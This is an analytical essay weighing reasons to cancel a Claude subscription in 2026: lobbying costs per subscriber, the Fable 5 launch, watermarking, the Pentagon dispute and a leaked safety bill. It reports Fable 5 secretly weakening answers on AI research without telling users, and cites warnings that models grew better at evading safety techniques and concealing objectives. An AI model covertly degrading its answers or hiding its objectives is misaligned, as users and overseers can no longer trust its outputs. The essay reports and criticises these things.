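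The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle whether limits on distillation would be good policy. Someone could think both that Anthropic was wrong to use pirated books and that Moonshot was wrong to copy Claude. Masnick's doubt about the timing is reasonable, but it relies partly on unnamed people and concerns only Fable 5. A Chinese company could have used earlier Claude models, and Anthropic complained about Alibaba before Kimi K3 was released.

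### What Anthropic spends on federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter. Anthropic reported $1.6 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It reported $1.97 million for the second, which Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counts as its highest total since it began lobbying in March 2024. The two quarters add up to about $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025.

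The increase is steep, but the sums are ordinary for the industry. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $5.99 million for Meta, $3.57 million for Google and $1.2 million for OpenAI, also a company record.

Anthropic's filings list export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects its lobbyists raised. They also list military procurement, AI in health care and funding for an Energy Department programme called the Genesis Mission. The lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

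The filings don't show how much Anthropic spent on the lobbying that its critics dislike, because they don't divide the money between these subjects or specify what the company asked for. Anthropic may have spent some of the second-quarter total on persuading the Commerce Department to lift the order that had shut down Fable and Mythos. A customer who objects to safety rules would have little reason to object to that spending.

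Federal lobbying reports also omit election donations, the text of proposals, and lobbying in state capitals, where Anthropic has backed several safety laws. The public learned about Anthropic's own federal bill from Politico, which reported in October that the company's representatives had been quietly promoting it in Congress. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, took this as a sign that Anthropic does not want regulation "taken out of its own hands".

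### What one subscription contributes

A customer's share of Anthropic's lobbying can be estimated from the company's revenue. Rijo reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 gives second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion, which agrees with *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Lobbying of $1.97 million is 0.017% of that revenue. *Anthropic is pushing away its paying customers* (2026) is by a customer who paid $100 a month for a Claude Max plan, or $1,200 a year. At 0.017%, about 20 cents of that pays for federal lobbying.

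Anthropic also made election donations, giving $20 million to Public First Action in February and, as Earle reports, another $20 million in late July. It probably spent about $6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, when its revenue was $33.2 billion. The lobbying figure includes an estimate for the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent 23% more that quarter than in the second, and the estimate assumes that Anthropic's own spending grew at the same rate.

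| Spending counted | Amount | Share of revenue in the period | Yearly share of a $100-a-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | 0.017% | $0.20 |
| Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $3.5 million | 0.022% | $0.26 |
| Federal lobbying and election donations, January to September 2026 | about $46 million | 0.14% | $1.66 |

The three companies spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter. Even if Anthropic had spent all of it, the last figure would rise only to $1.84. Someone on the $20 plan would contribute about 33 cents a year. One of the roughly 250 customers that each pay more than $10 million a year would contribute at least about $14,000, still a trivial part of its bill.

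Two other sources of political money don't belong in the calculation. Anthropic's political action committee, AnthroPAC, takes voluntary contributions from employees, capped at $5,000 per person a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). A critic could reply that customers ultimately pay the salaries and made Amodei rich, but counting his donation as the company's would add less than four cents a year.

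The result is again about 20 cents if the lobbying is compared with profit instead of revenue, as a critic might prefer because most revenue goes on computing power. Lobbying is a larger percentage of profit, since Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was only $974 million, but each customer accounts for only a small part of that profit.

A more serious gap in the calculation is Anthropic's donation-matching programme, which cost the company $2 billion in the third quarter, fifty times as much as its two election donations. This was a non-cash charge, so subscription payments did not directly fund it, and the published figures don't show how much of the money will reach groups that campaign on AI. If a tenth did, and that tenth counted as political spending, the yearly contribution from a $100 plan would rise to about $9, still less than 1% of the subscription.

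So a customer who says "I am funding it" is right, but the amount is tiny. Someone troubled only by the money could keep Claude and more than offset the known contribution by giving $2 a year to a group on the other side. That would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product they like.

Leaving probably wouldn't reduce Anthropic's political spending by the $1.66. Between the first and second quarters, the company's revenue rose by 144% and its lobbying spending by about 25%, so it does not seem to spend a fixed share of its revenue on politics. In the third quarter it still donated $20 million despite an operating loss of $567 million. Its political spending is so small relative to the business that it would be among the last things a fall in subscriptions would force Anthropic to cut.

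The donations have achieved little so far. Public First Action gave $3 million to a group supporting Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future had targeted first, but he lost to another Democrat. By September, Public First Action had spent little of the rest of the money.

### Leaving to send a message, or to stay out of it

Without the argument about money, the case for cancelling could rest on the message it sends. Valdarrama said publicly why he was leaving. If he had cancelled silently, the company would have learned nothing about his politics.

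A public cancellation can also influence people outside the company. In October 2025 Amodei argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because so many of them were its customers. If many software developers left and blamed the lobbying, legislators would have reason to doubt that Anthropic's customers were comfortable with its proposals. One person's departure is weak evidence of discomfort among customers, but it may encourage others to speak up.

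In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors of political backlash and said that the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. Lansing concluded that the company had weighed the risk and decided it was worth taking. Customers who want to change its position would therefore have to cause it more trouble than it has already decided to accept.

Alternatively, a customer may not want to be associated with the lobbying. A vegetarian may turn down meat that would otherwise be thrown away, knowing that this saves no animal. Similarly, someone who thinks Anthropic is trying to suppress competition may not want to give it even 20 cents for that purpose. Pointing out that the sum is small doesn't answer this objection, because the customer objects to contributing anything at all.

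A customer who objects to lobbying in general has fewer alternatives, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all lobby too. One who objects only to rules that burden open models has more choice, but should check which rules a new supplier supports, as well as whether it signed the July letter.

Masnick's comparison with Linux suggests a better reason to leave than either of these. If open models are becoming shared infrastructure, a customer who moves to one helps build it by reporting faults, writing tools or paying a company to host the model. The whole $1,200 a year could then support the competition the customer values, whereas cancelling withdraws less than $2 from politics. This benefit doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, or on anyone there noticing that the customer has left. But a hosting company may pass nothing on to the firm that trained the model. A customer who wants to support the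 makers of open models has to buy from them directly, and many of the best makers are in China.

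## The case for leaving: safety measures that restrict what customers can do

A customer with no opinion on lobbying may still object to what Anthropic's safety policies do to Claude. Most such complaints in 2026 came from three episodes. In June Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, that gave deliberately weakened answers to some questions about AI research without telling the user. Three days later the company switched the model off worldwide to comply with a government order. In August it announced that it would put an invisible watermark in Claude's text.

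### The hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but separate programs called classifiers screen requests to it. When someone asked Fable 5 for help with hacking or risky biology, they got a notice, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier models without notifying the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a statement in the original system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with each major model, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to its weights. The limit covered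 work such as building the systems that train large models and designing the chips they run on.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours, over one paragraph in a 319-page document. Anthropic had disclosed the policy there but hidden each use of it. It estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, or about one request in 3,300. The estimate was less reassuring because nobody could tell whether their own request was affected. An engineer who got a bad answer about a training system couldn't know whether Fable 5 had made a mistake, Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose, or a classifier had misread an innocent question.

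The critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken answers without telling the user, in a post quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI. Goldman reported that he also thought the "secret sabotage" would do political damage, because it greatly "raises the status of the argument that AI safety has been hype" to excuse monopoly.

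Ball's point is about trust, because many of the rules Anthropic supports rely on companies to report honestly on their own models. Legislators will find it harder to trust those reports once a company known for safety has given safety as its reason for misleading customers. Someone who wants strict rules therefore has at least as much reason to be angry as someone who opposes them. Anthropic's conduct isn't evidence against the rules themselves, since it can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

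Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and raise few false alarms, and Anthropic chose one because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly as well as safely. The explanation is believable, but it amounts to an admission that the company put its launch date ahead of its customers' ability to trust the answers.

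The limit itself stayed in place. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps now pass a flagged request to the latest Opus model and notify the user, while businesses that send requests from their own software get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. Silicon Canals reported that the classifiers were already raising some at launch, when they sent routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines to the weaker model.

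Many critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. The blog post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that withholding the newest abilities from AI research would probably have caused uproar even without the secrecy, though it concedes that Anthropic's stated target was narrower than AI research as a whole. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

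Anthropic kept the limit because it worries about speeding up other AI companies that build equally risky models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it admits it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use the model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the company's lead grew. The argument is also weakened by the system card, in which Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A model that speeds up Anthropic only modestly would presumably do no more for its competitors. The limit also makes no exception for competitors whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's.

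In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng called the limit "a raw demonstration of power". He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding anyone to write competing software with its tools, and noted that Anthropic had benefited from research that his former team at Google published freely. But Microsoft could not plausibly claim that a rival word processor was dangerous, so the comparison works only if Anthropic's safety reason is empty, as Ng thinks it is. A customer who takes the danger of an AI race seriously might defend the limit, but would have good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to decide which companies are careful enough to get the help.

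The limit that Anthropic later trained into Fable 5.2 brought back part of the problem. Users get no notice when a weakness comes from training, so they again have to guess why an answer is poor.

### The 30-day retention rule

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic will also start keeping business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or any later model at least as capable. The company said it would use the data to deal with malicious activity and not to train new models.

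The rule's purpose is reasonable, since a company can't investigate an attack it has no record of. But the rule affects far more customers than the limit on AI research does. A law firm that has promised clients not to leave copies of their documents with outsiders has to break the promise, renegotiate it or do without the model. It can use a weaker Claude model for now, but that model will fall further behind each time Anthropic releases a better one with the same condition.

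Ng objected to how sudden the change was. A business that builds its product on Claude needs the terms to stay roughly the same, and he thought changes like this had made software developers doubt the stability of every closed model, not just Anthropic's. That concern is a better reason to keep a second supplier ready than to move everything to one of Anthropic's closed-model competitors, which can change their terms too.

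### The June shutdown

The government order of 12 June was more drastic, taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. The Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology to require a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Ng notes that this covered foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check everyone's nationality, so Americans also lost access, although the order didn't forbid them to use the models.

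Critics soon saw irony in this, because Anthropic had asked that same month for a government power to block dangerous models, yet protested when the government blocked two of its own. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, described Anthropic's situation as a "crisis of its own making" after six months in which the company had warned of a civilisational challenge, withheld its most powerful model and called for a coordinated slowdown.

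One accusation is that Anthropic is inconsistent because it wants the government to be able to stop other companies' models but not its own. The company can reply that it can object to the June order and still support regulation, because it asked for a power that would hold all the largest AI companies to the same tests. The June order applied to one company and sorted users by nationality.

The reply rebuts the charge of hypocrisy, but Anthropic's proposal still has a problem. Almost any company whose model a regulator blocks will say, as Anthropic did, that the decision is disproportionate and that people can get the same capability elsewhere. A uniform test would partly answer the second complaint, since American competitors with the same capability would fail it too, but it couldn't remove an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The proposal's threshold, a "significant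 risk" of catastrophe, also leaves room for judgement, so officials who dislike a company could abuse a power Congress had granted for good reasons. Anthropic's experience in June is evidence that such a law should be written tightly and should require regulators to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal.

The other accusation is that Anthropic brought the order on itself. Ng quotes a joke by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who compared Anthropic's marketing to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. Ng argues that this kind of marketing makes the government more likely to believe the company and restrict its product. He doesn't think Anthropic has built anything like a bomb, and he opposed the order.

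This is plausible, but the administration had other reasons to be hard on Anthropic, having been in a legal fight with the company since the Pentagon dispute earlier in the year. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and gave the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic as an example. If the order was partly retaliation, Anthropic's warnings may have been more a justification for it than a motive.

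For a customer who just needs a working model, Claude is somewhat riskier to depend on because officials acted against it and not against ChatGPT or Gemini, whether out of fear or hostility. But Commerce could use the same power on any American company. Ng reports that the order prompted governments around the world, including US allies, to discuss how to secure AI that Washington can't cut off. Switching from one American closed model to another would not give them that.

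### The text watermark

In the second week of August, Anthropic drew attention to its plan to add a watermark to Claude's text, a pattern that software can detect but readers can't see. Many users disliked this change more than either of the previous two.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes roughly one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates for the next, such as "grey" and "overcast" in a description of the weather. Normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key combined with the previous few words determines it. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether those in a long passage follow the pattern and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user.

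The evidence is against the fear that this would make Claude write worse. Google DeepMind, which developed the technique, tested it on part of its Gemini model's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. Uuk (2026) also reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected the claim.

Most of the people who told reporters they had cancelled were instead worried about the watermark showing up in their work. Business Insider found dozens of posts on X by people who said they had left over the watermark, and interviewed four of them. One was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). He cancelled a Claude Max plan that starts at $100 a month and was moving to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok, xAI's model. He feared that the mark would appear in work he had written himself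 and only asked Claude to translate, spell-check or lightly summarise. That could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI. Others worried about clients finding the mark in their code.

Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) cautions that these are individual reactions, and Anthropic told Business Insider it had seen no overall rise in cancellations. Some of those who left may not have received watermarked text. Press reports dated the start of watermarking to 2 August, but in its 14 August post Anthropic referred to "future Claude models" and promised to add the older ones over the following months.

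Villarroya was partly right about what the watermark would cover. Anthropic says it attaches only to words that Claude chooses. A spell-check leaves nearly all of the author's words in place, so there may be too little of the watermark to detect. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the whole text is marked. Code carries less of the watermark than ordinary prose because changing a term often breaks the program.

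A detected mark also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Anthropic acknowledges this, but a suspicious examiner may ignore the distinction. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which reflects the position in early December, lists educational organisations, regulators, journalists and researchers among those that can apply to use the company's detector. A student has more to fear from the mark than a freelance programmer whose clients mostly can't test for it yet.

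#### Whether the law required it

European law did require something like this. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has obliged companies that offer generative AI in Europe to mark its output in a machine-readable form. OpenAI, a competitor with no reason to make excuses for Anthropic, describes the duty in the same way in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* and applies it to text. A separate code of practice sets out how to comply. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the code is voluntary, but that companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act.

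Anthropic clearly went further than the Act by applying the watermark worldwide. It said it had no durable way yet to limit the mark by region. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, argued that Anthropic had also gone too far by marking text that Claude had only proofread, since the Act exempts standard editing such as grammar correction. Anthropic's explanation the next day makes this a smaller problem than Stan suggested. It is still a problem, because software that marks words as the model picks them can't distinguish exempt tasks from others. An American customer who never deals with Europe can fairly complain that Anthropic could have waited until it could separate the two markets.

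#### What competitors did

Anthropic's main competitors accepted the same commitments. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories to the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* also lists OpenAI. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presented Google's watermarking technology as part of the company's contribution.

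The companies did not all move at the same speed. In August OpenAI was marking images and audio, but it did not set out its plan for text, a phased approach, until 5 October. Earlier, in August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported that the company had had a text watermark ready for about a year but was divided over releasing it. The company had reason to fear for its sales, because some users said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked.

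So a customer who left Claude for another large company's model in August probably only delayed the watermark, at least if they live in Europe. The duty also applies to xAI there, whether or not it signed the code. An open-weight model is a surer way to avoid the watermark, because whoever runs it controls how it picks each word and can leave the watermark off.

Other people's interests are at stake as well as customers'. Someone whose own essay gets flagged after a translation has a legitimate grievance, and the unfairness should trouble other people too. A customer who promised a client original work and delivered Claude's also has a reason to cancel, but not one that should trouble anyone else, because they are objecting to the purpose of the law, which is to let other people find out when AI wrote something.

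### Complaints about price, tools and competition

Many customers were already angry with Anthropic for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2026, the company stopped subscribers from running outside agent programs such as OpenClaw on their flat fee, and BeInCrypto reported that some cancelled immediately. One afternoon of automated debugging could use more than $1,000 of computing at Anthropic's metered prices, while those subscriptions cost $200. The company offered a credit worth one month's fee, discounts on extra usage, and full refunds to anyone who left.

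Anthropic had already tightened usage limits at busy times of day, which it expected to affect up to 7% of users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Subscription Shift Signals New AI Pricing Era*. In the same month, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described complaints from some of Claude's heaviest users that its performance had declined. Goldman mentions earlier complaints that year about changes Anthropic had made, with little publicity, to its coding tool, Claude Code. Users who already suspected the company of quietly giving them a worse product were unlikely to forgive it when they read in June that Fable 5 was designed to do so.

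In May Anthropic allowed outside agents again, but put them on a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw a chance to win heavy users over to Codex, its coding agent. These customers wanted more computing power for their money. Higher limits would have satisfied them even with every safety restriction in place, and dropping the restrictions alone would not have helped.

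The Wall Street Journal's July report found a similar mixture of commercial complaints and anger over safety. Two months later, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) listed the watermark first among the reasons for leaving Claude, but most of the reasons were commercial: limits on outside agents, usage that runs out in long sessions, a slow voice mode, and no proper image, video or music generation. Counting departing customers without considering their reasons would greatly overstate opposition to safety measures.

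One complaint in the Journal's report was that Anthropic had begun to compete with its partner Figma. This complaint is harder to separate from the rest because AI researchers made a similar one in June, accusing a supplier they relied on of using its position against them. Anthropic had a safety reason for limiting AI research and none for competing with Figma, but both moves helped its business. Lifting every safety restriction would do little for a software developer who fears being next, because Anthropic could still launch a competing product.

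## The case from people who want stricter rules

Some customers think the limits on AI companies are too weak, but they disagree about whether to buy from Anthropic. One group buys Claude because Anthropic asks for rules that most of its competitors resist. Another avoids both Claude and ChatGPT, either because Anthropic has weakened its own promises or because money spent at any frontier company helps pay for more dangerous models.

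The first group got its biggest boost in February 2026, from a dispute that had little to do with AI regulation.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) traces Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to talks in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon approached the company about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. Anthropic's terms forbade customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses".

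Both sides had reasonable concerns. A government can change or reinterpret its laws, so a promise to obey them would have protected people less than Anthropic's ban. The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations the software could support.

*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add the new wording to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and the Pentagon ended its contract. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

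According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, the Pentagon agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those it had just refused Anthropic. Many people still saw the deal as a betrayal, and Altman soon amended it to strengthen the safeguards. He admitted to employees that rushing the deal had made OpenAI look "opportunistic and sloppy". The difference between the two companies' terms may therefore have been smaller than the later difference in their reputations.

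In early March Hegseth formally labelled Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. An internal memorandum gave two main reasons besides the refusal: Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards and weights, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The memorandum's author feared that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

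#### Two labels and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws. This allowed two courts to reach opposite results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one of the labels. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Lin found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The ruling did not oblige the military to use Claude, and MeriTalk noted that the Pentagon could still drop the company by lawful means. Lin also ruled against eight other agencies that had ordered that their use of Anthropic's products stop.

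On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under the broader law at issue. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

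On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

Neither court found that the government had punished Anthropic for wanting AI regulation. Lin found that it had retaliated against the company for its criticism of the government. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation". Someone who bought Claude in March to reward Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon was therefore rewarding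 a limit on military use, and might have had no opinion on licences or pre-release testing.

### What QuitGPT wanted

The QuitGPT campaign asked people to cancel ChatGPT and stop using it. *Is any AI safe from your boycott?*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Felix, describes three grievances. US immigration authorities were reportedly using OpenAI's technology in their deportation campaign, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's main fundraising body. The third grievance, the Pentagon deal, then brought QuitGPT far more attention.

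Neither Felix nor Axios named the organisers. Axios quoted the operator of the campaign's Instagram account, who reported about 10,000 new followers after the deal. QuitGPT estimated that 4 million people had "taken action", which is not a count of cancelled subscriptions.

Brockman's donation mattered to people who did not want to enrich a Trump donor. It was separate from his support for Leading the Future, the group that opposes state AI laws. A supporter of AI regulation could object to both, but QuitGPT's complaint was about the president and his policies. Subscriptions were also only indirectly linked to the donation, since it was a personal gift, like Amodei's smaller one to the other side.

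QuitGPT was mostly about military use, immigration enforcement and party politics, so it would be a mistake to assume that its supporters want frontier-model regulation. Someone who opposed every proposed AI law could have joined it, and a Trump supporter who wanted strict AI laws might have found it repellent.

The dispute still matters to people who want such regulation, because it gives some evidence of how Anthropic behaves under pressure. The company gave up a contract and accepted a fight with its own government to keep two restrictions. Nolan reports that the company warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Anthropic also gained customers by refusing, but it could not have been sure beforehand that it would.

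### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

In October, people who had admired Anthropic's policy work got a reason to doubt it. On the 16th, Politico published the confidential draft of the federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
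- The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its maker's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. No other agency or official could suspend it.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
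- Federal law would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

According to a petition hosted by Civic Shout, the bill would also exempt certain safety records from public information requests. The petition is campaign material and does not specify which records. Some secrecy would be sensible, since a report on a model's ability to help make a weapon could be dangerous. But a broad exemption would prevent outsiders from checking whether the evaluators and the department were doing their jobs.

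The threshold of 50 people attracted the most attention, and some of the coverage was misleading. According to the full headline of Wilkins (2026), *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government*, the government would step in only when a model was about to kill more than 50 people. The headline leaves out injuries and financial damage, although the article mentions both. The threshold also refers to predicted harm, so the government could act before anyone died.

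Anthropic took the figure from California law, which uses it to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for and disclose. A high threshold there means that companies disclose less about smaller dangers. In the draft bill, the same threshold would have prevented the federal government from using this power to stop a model that threatened, say, 40 lives.

#### What safety advocates objected to

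The critics were also concerned about the draft's rules for outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the version of the FRONTIER Act that two members of Congress introduced in July. Both would have required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least demanding audits.

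The court procedure was a bigger obstacle to blocking a model. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the AI company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

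Calvin also thought the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would keep state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not fix this later with stricter rules, because it would have no power to set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Any change would need another act of Congress.

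Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates its own development. But the critics had good reason to consider the whole package weak, because a government that has to win a difficult court case before it can act may act too late to help.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's public proposal. In its June plan, Anthropic proposed letting the government block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and opposed overriding state safety laws without an equally strong federal law. A customer who chose Claude because of that plan was supporting a company that privately asked Congress for less.

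#### Anthropic's explanation

A spokesperson first defended the proposals as "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's June framework written as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

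He promised to revise the provisions on state law to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He made no equally firm promise about blocking. Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but also wanted to guard against abuse of the power. He agreed that the government must be able to meet the standard of proof when it needs to, and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold.

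Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison worked against Anthropic. Under the US workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Frontier AI could also cause irreversible damage, so he wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards. The government had already done something like this to Fable 5 in June, in a way he considered terrible.

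Anthropic's fear of abuse was understandable after the Pentagon label and the June order. But a rapid court hearing after a model comes down would also protect against abuse, and would not leave a dangerous model running during the legal dispute. On this point Mowshowitz's proposal seems better than the draft, provided the hearing is rapid in practice.

Amodei explained further on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he had not read the text, and he said his staff had gone beyond what he intended and written the state-law language too broadly. This makes it less likely that he personally chose to weaken the June plan. It also means that Anthropic offered legislators a bill before its chief executive had read it, on a subject he considers one of the most important in the world.

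By then, Amodei (2026) had proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would go well beyond the leaked draft. It would place evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Customers who care about the difference should look at the bills Anthropic actually promotes in 2027, because the October leak showed that its essays and draft legislation can differ.

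### The weakened promise to pause

Anthropic had already disappointed some safety advocates in early 2026. Its safety policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. The company weakened that commitment as competition in the industry grew.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She had always had a low opinion of the policy, which in her view focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm that chatbots can already do, such as making ordinary errors. That criticism would apply even if Anthropic had kept its promise. People who worry mainly about catastrophe object instead that the company gave up a firm commitment when keeping it might have become expensive.

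Amodei now considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That assurance is weaker than the old commitment because it depends on the company changing its mind about its own business, and no outside test would require it to reconsider.

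### The argument for avoiding every frontier company

Groups such as PauseAI want governments to halt the training of more powerful models until someone can show how to build them safely. People who share that aim care less about Anthropic's record on particular bills than about its building frontier models at all.

People who want stricter rules argue that only investors and large technology companies can supply the money and computing power needed to stay at the frontier, and that these backers expect growth in return. A company that depends on them has to keep releasing stronger models, whatever its founders intended, and each release gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Customers supply the revenue that persuades investors to continue. On this view, a careful company can make the race more respectable without slowing it down.

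Anthropic's documents support parts of this argument. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, so the product customers pay for also helps build its successor. It also warned that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Amodei concedes that a company leading the field also speeds it up.

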